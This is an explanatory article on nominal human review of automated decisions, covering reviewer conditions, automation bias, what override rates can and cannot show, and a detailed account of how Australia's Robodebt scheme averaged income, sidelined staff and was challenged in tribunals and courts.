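# Nominal Human Review of Automated Decisions: Robodebt, the Dutch Childcare Benefits Affair, the Tempe Crash and AI Targeting in Gaza

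## What a human reviewer needs in order to change an automated decision

Human review of an automated decision is any step at which an organisation assigns a person to check, approve or stop what an automated system proposes or does. Welfare agencies, tax authorities, hospitals, police forces and armies use it, mostly to guard against the system's mistakes. An automated system can be as simple as a fixed formula that turns income records into debts, with no artificial intelligence involved.

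Review is nominal when it exists on paper but gives the assigned reviewer little or no real chance to change the outcome. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, warns that a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted output was correct. Nor does it establish that the reviewer was free to reject it. A reviewer's capacity to intervene, meaning whether they could have noticed an error and changed the outcome, depends on where in the process they stand and what the organisation gives them to work with.

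### Approving, interrupting and reviewing complaints

Human review arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If a person must approve each decision, no decision takes effect until they do. If a person watches a running system and may interrupt it, the system's decisions take effect unless they step in. If a person reviews a decision only after a complaint, it has already taken effect and stays in force until someone objects.

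Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person who approves a machine's action a "gate" and a person who can interrupt it a "switch". On a widely used scale of automation levels, the computer acts at level 5 only if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes within a limited time. A human who does nothing therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6, yet Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats the move from one level to the other as one more small step. One machine can combine several arrangements. In their example, a car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes but brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to object.

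Baum and Laux dispute that mandatory approval is the strongest safeguard. They reserve the word "oversight" for a person who is prepared and able to correct a process that would otherwise run without them. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case is part of the process, and if the clicking is routine, nobody is overseeing it. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since a caseworker who reads every file before approving it does both jobs. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they expect the combination to reduce that person's critical distance somewhat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when the caseload grows.

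Review after a complaint has a different weakness, because the reviewer sees only the decisions that somebody contests. People may not know the procedure, or may fear that complaining will count against them. For that reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises against judging an appeal process by the number of cases it receives, and recommends checking whether a different person really re-examines the decision. Even a good appeal comes after the debt notice has arrived or the payment has stopped.

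### Five conditions for the capacity to intervene

Wherever the reviewer stands, they need authority, information, time, attention and backing.

A reviewer needs authority, meaning that their judgement can affect the decision. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

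A reviewer needs enough information to judge whether the output is right. A loan officer who sees the word "decline" but not the income figure behind it cannot discover that the system read a monthly salary as an annual one, however long she looks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. More explanation does not always help. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with machine recommendations. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A reviewer needs material for checking the output independently, which a plausible account of the machine's reasoning does not provide.

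The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. A reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Social media moderators often have seconds to judge material that software has flagged. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI in software development and security, offers a usable test: the time allowed for the decision must be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

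Reviewers can have everything else they need and still stop paying attention. An airport screener has a clear X-ray image and the power to open the bag, but almost every bag is harmless, so the screener's attention drifts. Some airports therefore use software that inserts fake images of weapons into the scans at unpredictable times and shows screeners afterwards whether they caught them.

A reviewer needs the organisation's backing to object without being penalised. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of help. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can also discourage overrides. The EDPS's *Checklist on human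 intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers whether operators can halt an entire system without risk of reprisal, and whether they have a maximum workload per shift.

A reviewer who meets four of the conditions may still be unable to change a decision. Someone with ample time who cannot see the evidence has little basis for an objection, and an objection based on good evidence achieves little if no one acts on it.

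### Causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by starting from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and asking what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They identify four requirements. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about one's situation, including which action would avert the harm. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected.

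Authority corresponds to causal power, and information to epistemic access. Attention falls mostly under self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would normally wander. Time affects both epistemic access and causal power, because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning and, in extreme cases, too short to press the button.

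Backing is the hardest condition to place. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive. An override that earns the reviewer a bad appraisal is the second kind, because the prospect of the appraisal affects the reviewer's intentions but leaves their causal power intact. Sterz and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a duty to file a report after each override may deter people who doubt that they could justify the override. The five conditions include backing under the organisation's conduct because investigators can document it, in targets and instructions, more easily than what a caseworker wanted.

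That choice leaves a gap, because a prejudiced admissions officer might have all five conditions in place and use them to mark down applicants of colour. Sterz and colleagues would call that oversight ineffective, and their account is more complete on this point.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so a reviewer who lacked one of them was not responsible, even if they signed off on the decision. Gaube and colleagues warn of the resulting illusion of control, in which people carry responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Reviewers seem to notice when they lack control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash, though these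 feelings don't establish who was at fault.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a matter of degree, and so is a reviewer's capacity to intervene. Often, a reviewer could in principle have rejected some of the automated decisions, but doing so would have had drawbacks.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

Two well-studied habits weaken human review even when the reviewer has the formal power to intervene. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

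Complacent reviewers stop looking for evidence, as when a doctor no longer opens the scans that the software has cleared. Automation bias can lead reviewers to follow the machine even when they have the evidence in front of them. For example, a doctor might see a shadow on a scan but drop the concern because the software reported nothing.

Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, traces both to how people distribute attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring. Automation bias produces errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are hard to tell apart from complacency because both look to an observer like a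 failure to notice.

Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to system failures during training reduced the bias. These findings are compatible because training can reduce the bias without eliminating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their choices.

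Sterz and colleagues note that a reviewer can reasonably turn to other work when a system is nearly always right, so neither habit is simply laziness. But the organisation has usually relied on the reviewer to catch the rare case in which the system is wrong.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

A reviewer overrides a system by replacing or stopping its output, and the share of cases overridden is the easiest thing to count. Spanish police use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. According to the EDPS, this figure may reflect well-placed trust in a good tool, or it may mean that officers had stopped exercising their own judgement.

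Invented numbers show how wide the range is. Two offices each process 10,000 automated decisions, and in both the reviewers override 1 percent.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions by the system | 120 | 2,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 96 | 100 |
| System errors that remained | 24 | 1,900 |
| Share of system errors caught | 80% | 5% |

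Office A has a good system and alert reviewers, who caught most of the system's wrong decisions but also wrongly overrode four correct ones. Office B's reviewers may be just as careful, but the rules let them override a decision only when the file belongs to the wrong person. They made no mistaken overrides, and the office issued 1,900 wrong decisions.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. The override rate *r* is then

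*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Knowing only *r* leaves one equation with three unknowns. Measuring the error rate, *e*, helps a good deal because the share of errors caught cannot exceed *r* divided by *e*. That limit is 1/20, or 5 percent, for Office B and about 83 percent for Office A.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing. That inference requires a large enough sample, because with an error rate of 1 percent, a batch of fifty decisions contains no errors about 60 percent of the time.

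A higher rate does not prove that review is good either. Reviewers who reversed 100 of Office A's decisions at random would also report 1 percent, and would on average correct one error and spoil 99 sound decisions. The EDPS checklist treats a frequent need for correction as a sign that the organisation should not be using the system yet.

Planted errors give better evidence, and both the checklist and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommend them. They test whether reviewers notice errors, but a caseworker in Office B might spot every planted error and still have no permitted way to correct a real one. To find out why a rate is low, someone has to look at the rules, screens and quotas, and at what happened to people who objected.

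### The cases and the evidence behind them

Investigators had very unequal access to such material. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an Australian public inquiry into automated welfare debts, heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, so it could compare what officials said with what they had written at the time. For the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, the main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's investigators had video of the operator and an interview with her. They also had system data that, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, timed events to a tenth of a second.

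*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham for reports that targets in Gaza were approved in as little as twenty seconds. Abraham's sources were anonymous intelligence officers, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against military records.

| Case | Decision | Human role | Who investigated | Evidence |
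|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Whether a welfare recipient owed a debt | Agency staff; appeal bodies after a complaint | Royal commission | Testimony, internal documents |
| Aged-care assessments, Australia | How much home-care support an older person receives | Assessor who interviews the applicant | Journalists and parliamentarians | Official guidance, accounts from assessors and applicants |
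| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Whether a family's claim was valid | Caseworker who checked claims that a risk model had selected | Parliamentary committees, data protection authority | Testimony, internal documents, examination of data processing |
| Tempe crash, United States | Whether a test vehicle should brake | Operator who watched and could take over | NTSB | System data, video, interview |
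| AI targeting, Gaza | Whether to attack a person whom software had marked | Intelligence officer who approved the target | Journalists, human rights organisations | Anonymous officers' accounts |

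## Robodebt: how debts were calculated and where people were removed

Robodebt is the popular name for a program that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, compared benefit records with tax records and demanded money from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. Staff were much more involved in some versions of the program than in others, so a description that is accurate for 2015 can be wrong for 2016.

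The evidence is mostly government documents and sworn testimony. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Glenn was Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and his office visited DHS and obtained its internal papers while the program was running. The Royal Commission later saw far more documents, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the overview from the Commission's report.

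### From tax record to debt notice

Australian employers tell the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) how much they paid each worker in a financial year, and between which dates. But a person's welfare entitlement each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, and recipients report their earnings to Centrelink as they go.

DHS sent the ATO a file of everyone who had received income support in a given year, and the ATO returned the income that employers had reported for them. Software then compared each person's total income in the ATO data with the total they had declared to Centrelink. It ignored trivial mismatches, such as an employer's name without "Pty Ltd", and ranked the rest by the size of the gap and the time the person had spent on benefits. This left roughly 300,000 likely overpayments a year.

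In the online version of the scheme, the system sent each selected person a letter through the government website myGov or to their last known address. The person had 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. If they did nothing, the system sent a reminder. If they still did nothing, it spread the employer's income figure evenly over the period of employment, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and issued a debt notice for the difference.

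The system could also average the income of people who replied. If someone entered payslips for only part of the period, it averaged the rest of their income over the remaining fortnights. Others went online and confirmed that the annual total was correct, as the letter invited them to do, and the system averaged that total too. The Commission found that they had no warning this would happen.

### How averaging turned correct reports into debts

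Suppose a person earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a financial year and then loses the job. They claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report no earnings. The employer correctly reports $26,000 to the ATO but gives the whole financial year as the period of employment, which the tax rules allowed. Averaging divides the $26,000 by 26, which gives $1,000 a fortnight.

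| Fortnights | Actual earnings, each | Reported to Centrelink, each | Earnings after averaging, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | $2,000 | No claim | $1,000 |
| 14–26 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Averaging understates the person's income in the first half of the year, but this does not help them because they were not claiming benefits then. In the second half, it makes them appear to have hidden income of $1,000 a fortnight.

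To illustrate the resulting debt, suppose a simplified income test in which the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and a recipient can earn $100 before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would cut the benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $5,850, which the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises to $6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

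The same thing happens with less extreme work patterns. Let *Y* be the pay that an employer reported, *n* the number of fortnights in the period and *d* the income that the recipient declared for a particular fortnight. The system inferred undeclared income of

*Y* / *n* − *d*

whenever that was above zero. For an honest recipient, *d* equals actual earnings, so the result is zero in every fortnight only if the person earned exactly the same amount each time. Anyone with uneven pay has at least one fortnight below their own average. If they were on benefits in that fortnight, and the gap was large enough to affect their payment, the system calculated an overpayment.

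Accurate employment dates would have prevented the debt in the worked example, because the system would have spread the $26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights. But employers often reported imprecise dates. Glenn gives the example of a student who works two weeks in each holiday break. The employer may report one continuous period from the first day to the last, and averaging then assigns wages to the months in between.

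One complainant, whom Glenn calls Ms C, studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. She agreed with the annual totals on the screen and received a debt of $4,386.09. One of her former employers had closed, and another had archived its records. After the Ombudsman's office took up her complaint, DHS said a manual reassessment had cut the debt to $507.55.

Averaging could also favour recipients, and Glenn found cases in which it had. He asked DHS how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and DHS replied that it had never modelled this. DHS had already warned staff in its guidelines that averaging could give incorrect results for people who had worked only part of a year or whose income varied.

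### What compliance officers did before July 2015

Before the scheme, DHS selected about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies each year and assigned each one to a compliance officer. The officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If the discrepancy remained, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof. If the notice produced nothing useful, the officer could use statutory powers to obtain fortnightly payroll records from the employer.

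The officer then entered the earnings into a calculation tool, decided whether there was a debt, and considered whether the person's conduct justified the 10 percent penalty. DHS already used averaging, but its guidelines allowed it only after officers had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income.

This work changed outcomes. An officer might find that income that seemed undeclared had been reported under another name, such as "Maccas" where the tax record listed McDonald's. According to departmental figures that Glenn cites, 17 percent of discrepancies in 2007 and 25.5 percent in 2010 did not lead to debt recovery after DHS contacted the person.

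### The pilot and the manual stage, 2015 to 2016

DHS tested a new approach in 2015 on about 2,600 people. Staff still calculated the debts, sometimes while on the phone with the recipient. Only 40 percent of recipients contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those chose to use the ATO's figures. So about four in five recipients supplied nothing to replace the tax data. The Commission concluded from the low contact rate that DHS could have expected most people in the automated system to receive averaged debts.

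From July 2015, while DHS was still building the online system, officers applied its method by hand to 100,000 cases. They no longer asked employers for payroll records, and they sent an ordinary letter instead of the legal notice. If the recipient did not reply, or replied incompletely, the officer averaged the ATO figure and calculated the debt from that average.

The manual stage comes closest to nominal review by a caseworker. A person handled every file, but DHS had withdrawn the main way to check whether the averaged income matched actual earnings. An officer who suspected a mistake could wait for the recipient to call, but most recipients did not. Those who did call fared better. Glenn points out that they reached someone who could listen to an explanation, exercise judgement and enter the right data.

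### The Online Compliance Intervention, 2016 to 2017

The Online Compliance Intervention began in July 2016 with about 1,000 people and went into full operation in September. Software now selected the cases, sent the letters, calculated the debts and issued the notices. It also added the 10 percent penalty unless the recipient reported personal circumstances that had affected their ability to declare income correctly.

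A compliance officer became involved mainly when the system rejected a recipient's entry and logged it as an "error". The officer either fixed the problem and returned the case to the system, or assessed the evidence manually. If a recipient never replied, nobody at DHS considered whether the employment dates made sense, whether averaging suited that person's work or whether the recipient owed anything.

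For most debts, no officer reviewed the computer's results at this stage. DHS had planned it this way because the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. According to the Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, DHS employees deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to direct recipients to the website.

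Checking the debt calculations became largely the recipients' job. In the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee said that comparing annual tax data with fortnightly payments had been largely outsourced to them. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) likewise describes how responsibility for validating the algorithm's calculations shifted from Centrelink staff to citizens.

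Recipients were badly placed to do that work. They saw an annual total but no clear explanation of averaging. They had three weeks to find payslips that could be five years old, although DHS's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some former recipients had moved and never saw the letter. Former casual workers could only ask employers for records that an officer in the old process could have compelled the employers to produce.

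The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* describes the change as one in how facts were gathered, because debts were still calculated the same way. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but it understates the effect of routinely using income averaging, which had been a last resort. By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaged income for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those subject to it.

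### Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income, 2017 to 2019

DHS redesigned the online process and renamed it Employment Income Confirmation in February 2017, after heavy press criticism and discussions with the Ombudsman's office. People now had 28 days from receiving the letter to respond, and could use bank statements if they had no payslips. DHS said it would try to phone people who ignored two reminders.

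Compliance officers also regained part of their old role, handling cases in which the recipient disputed any aspect of the assessment, had neither payslips nor bank statements, or reported a complication such as compensation payments. Straightforward cases stayed in the automated process. If a recipient did not respond or accept a result, the system could still apply the ATO data without an officer deciding that this was appropriate. The penalty also remained automatic for people who gave no reason for failing to declare income.

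Check and Update Past Income was the last version of the scheme. BTW Media describes the later versions as having more staff involvement, but they still used averaging. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guidance page from the agency that succeeded DHS, lists all the stages and says the program used averaging where differences between tax data and reported income remained unexplained. Until November 2019, a debt could rest on averaged income alone, even if an officer had handled the file.

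### Comparing 20,000 reviews a year with 20,000 letters a week

The best-known statistic about the scheme's scale compares about 20,000 manual reviews a year with about 20,000 notifications a week in late 2016, although a notification is not the same thing as a review.

| Number | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 | Each year before July 2015 | Cases that an officer investigated |
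| 20,000 | Each week in late 2016 | Notifications from the online system |
| 126,571 | Calendar year 2016 | People who received a debt notice from the online system |
| 783,000 | Financial year 2016–17, estimated | Cases that DHS expected to open |

The 20,000 letters sent each week were probably first letters, each of which opened a case that might not end in a debt. The legal magazine LSJ calls them "automated debt notifications", which sounds like demands for payment, but at that rate debt notices would have passed the total for 2016 in less than seven weeks.

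DHS's own estimate allows a fairer comparison because both of its figures count cases. It described an increase from 20,000 to 783,000 cases a year, a factor of about 39. If each case had taken as long as before, DHS would have needed about 39 times as many officer hours to investigate them in the old way.

DHS stopped having officers investigate discrepancies just as it moved on to cases in which a discrepancy was less likely to mean an overpayment. Officers had already investigated the 20,000 or so riskiest files from each year, and the Commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money owed.

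Glenn was somewhat reassured that about 20 percent of the online cases ended without a debt after contact with the recipient, much as under the manual process. He objected to people calling this an error rate, and he was right that a first letter is not yet a wrong decision. But the 20 percent doesn't include debts that were too large, like Ms C's, or mistakes about people who never replied. The old and new processes could have matched on this measure while producing very different numbers of false debts.

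### Why the averaged debts were unlawful

The debts were unlawful because the evidence for them was inadequate. The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's income in each fortnight, and dividing an annual total by 26 does not show what the person earned in any particular fortnight. DHS nevertheless treated the averaged figure as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Glenn noted that social security law already allowed automated decisions, so the use of a computer did not in itself make the debts unlawful.

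In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how DHS assessed income.

Two Federal Court cases challenged the scheme's debts. In one, *Amato v Commonwealth*, Deanna Amato contested her averaged debt, and the government conceded in November 2019. The court declared by consent that the demand for payment was invalid, because the information behind it could not establish that she owed the money. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) says the court declared the scheme's debt notices invalid. Formally, the orders covered only Amato's debt, but the same objection applied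 to every debt based on averaging alone.

The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, had reached a similar view in September 2019. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

The second case, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, was a class action. The parties settled in 2020 and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, so the court never decided the legality of averaging after a contested trial. Murphy nonetheless called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", according to Civil Service World.

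Glenn had been more favourable in 2017, when he was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information DHS had at the time of each decision. That test did not establish whether the information was good enough to prove a debt. His office also had not received an honest account of the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, and that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated.

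### The Royal Commission's findings on automation

The Royal Commission published its report in July 2023, with chapter 17 devoted to automated decisions. In a passage that Murray and colleagues quote, it found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the Online Compliance Intervention. As a result, debts based on incorrect or misapplied data went out without review.

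Elea Wurth, a partner at the consulting firm Deloitte, examined the system for the Commission. She found a "relatively basic" automated system that used no artificial intelligence and could not learn from its mistakes, according to The New Daily (2023). The Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because its coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The system would keep averaging recipients' earnings in the same way, however many of them had uneven earnings.

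*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) cites the Commission's figures on the scheme's consequences. DHS raised debts against 433,000 people. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in claimed debts. The government had expected the welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Murray and colleagues put the scheme's eventual cost at A$565 million.

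According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission regarded the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm. In the same article, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the report's message as a need for "a human in the loop". The manual stage shows that having a human in the loop would not have been enough. Officers handled 100,000 cases in that period, and when recipients did not respond, the officers averaged their income just as the software later did. Restoring the officers would have prevented false debts only if DHS had also restored their duty to look for recipients' actual earnings.

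The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes two recommendations on automation, neither of which calls for a person to approve every decision. First, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, which the government took up in 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Where agencies automate decisions, the Commission wanted a clear route to review, plain explanations on their websites and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. Second, it recommended a body with the power to audit automated systems, including their fairness and ease of use.

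## Robodebt: what staff and appeal bodies could change

Several people could have stopped or corrected a wrong debt after Centrelink's software flagged a discrepancy. A compliance officer might handle the file, and a call-centre worker might speak to the recipient. A recipient who disputed the debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the scheme as a whole.

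| Position | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Correct the earnings if the recipient supplied proof | Had to average when proof was missing |
| Call-centre worker | Add notes to a recipient's record | Could not stop some automated steps |
| Internal review officer | Change or cancel a debt | Worked in a department that treated averaging as valid |
| Tribunal member | Change or cancel a debt and direct how DHS should recalculate it | Decided one case at a time |
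| Ombudsman | Investigate, publish findings and recommend changes | Could not cancel a debt |

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out what the Commission found about staff and appeal bodies. The findings about frontline staff rest on testimony from people who chose to come forward, and the Commission did not assume that every employee had the same experience. For the Ombudsman's investigation, the Commission also had emails officials sent each other at the time.

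### Compliance officers who objected

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland when DHS staff began averaging incomes by hand on a large scale in 2015. She saw that officers no longer collected the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and the department's Compliance Help Desk, and then her director and assistant director. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her complaint that DHS was asking officers to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". Taylor called this a fraudulent act.

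On her account, officers sometimes had the information they needed but lacked the authority to act on it. A 2014 DHS analysis supported her, finding that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. An officer who doubted the amount of an averaged debt was therefore nearly always right, although the percentage doesn't show how large the differences were or whom they favoured.

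In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (the most senior public servant) of DHS, emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied in February that Campbell was being misled, according to The Canberra Times. Taylor wrote that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months". The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* later praised Taylor for objecting that staff should not be "stealing from our customers".

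Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The Commission found that Campbell's statement to staff was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, told the Commission in January 2023 that managers had instructed her and her colleagues to "just get it done", with "no care on accuracy, no care on correctness". Blake has since sued the Commonwealth, as Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*. She alleges that when she objected to averaging in mid-2016, her team leader told her she could continue the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. She also alleges that managers checked her work more closely after she gave evidence.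 The Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness, and the case was still before the Federal Court in July 2026.

If Blake's account is right, none of her three options would have corrected a debt. A transfer would have spared her the work, but a colleague would have handled the same files under the same instructions.

A former compliance officer who testified under the pseudonym Craig Simpson worked on the scheme between May and December 2015, when staff still handled every file. The news report *Robodebt royal commission* quotes him on managers' "total obsession" with performance indicators and says that managers effectively told staff who raised concerns to "shut up". His evidence is one person's recollection, but it fits the Commission's wider conclusion that the focus on savings and numbers meant stopping was never an option.

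A former employee named Baker described a similar reaction. He said that whenever he and his colleagues raised concerns, they were told the system was "working as intended", according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023). Johnson (2023) reported anonymous submissions in which frontline workers said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These submissions are weaker evidence than Taylor's messages, which she wrote while the scheme was running and which the Commission could read.

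DHS did not consult frontline staff before introducing the scheme. From early 2017 their union, the Community and Public Sector Union, wrote to ministers and DHS executives about members' concerns, but received little meaningful response. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback.

### Call-centre workers and steps they could not stop

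Call-centre and customer service staff learned about wrong debts from the people who had received them. "Ms Smith", a pseudonymous witness who had spent more than 20 years at Centrelink, worried that the process was producing wrong debts and distressing recipients. She told the Commission that when she spoke up, colleagues criticised her and dismissed her concerns.

DHS had expected recipients to complete almost all reviews online. When this did not happen, it brought in short-term employees and, from 2018, workers from labour-hire companies to speak to callers. Some staff told the Commission they feared giving recipients wrong advice about their rights. Others felt unprepared for suicidal callers, and one described hearing several suicide attempts over the phone.

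Even a correct decision by a member of staff could fail to take effect. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces an example that the Welfare Rights and Advocacy Service gave to a Senate committee. One of the service's clients, a disability pensioner with an acquired brain injury, had a pause in debt recovery on their record. The computer still placed calls to the client, and staff could not override them.

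In 2017, Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, responded to public criticism by requiring a manual step before DHS calculated a debt using averaging. This restored some human work to the process but did not change what counted as proof of a debt. DHS still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 financial years.

### Internal review by the same department

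Internal review officers had more formal power than frontline staff. Under social security law, they could confirm, change or set aside a debt. They could correct an ordinary mistake, such as income that software had counted twice. Averaging was harder to correct because the department didn't regard it as a mistake.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews in 2017, agreed at the Commission's hearings that averaging could produce inaccurate debts. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), she described a view within the department that staff could rely on tax office data when they could not contact employers. Angus Scott, a lawyer assisting the Commission, put it to her that a decision is lawful only if there is evidence to support it. Even a reviewer who read the file carefully would confirm the debt if they accepted the tax data as evidence of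 fortnightly income.

Bundy's branch also received the tribunal's decisions. In April and May 2017 she sent Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of DHS, summaries of cases about the online system. The updated summary included a ruling of 8 March 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Bundy admitted she had never read the ruling itself. The Commission thought she should have read it and worked out its implications, but it attributed her failure partly to a departmental culture that left officers no room for such reflection.

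### Why tribunal decisions did not stop the scheme

Terry Carney, the tribunal member who made the ruling, was a law professor. Before deciding, he required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written reply it skipped two questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney set the debt aside because averaged tax data could not prove that the recipient had been overpaid. He directed DHS to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain from employers.

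Carney was far from alone. In his speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Emilios Kyrou (2024), a judge who was then the AAT's president, cites 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as proof of income or debt, and about 114 that accepted it. Members therefore questioned averaging in about four out of five of these cases.

Each decision settled one recipient's debt and did not bind other tribunal members. The 431 decisions also amount to only about one for every thousand people against whom DHS raised a debt. The Commission concluded that individual reviews could have no noticeable effect on a failure of this size.

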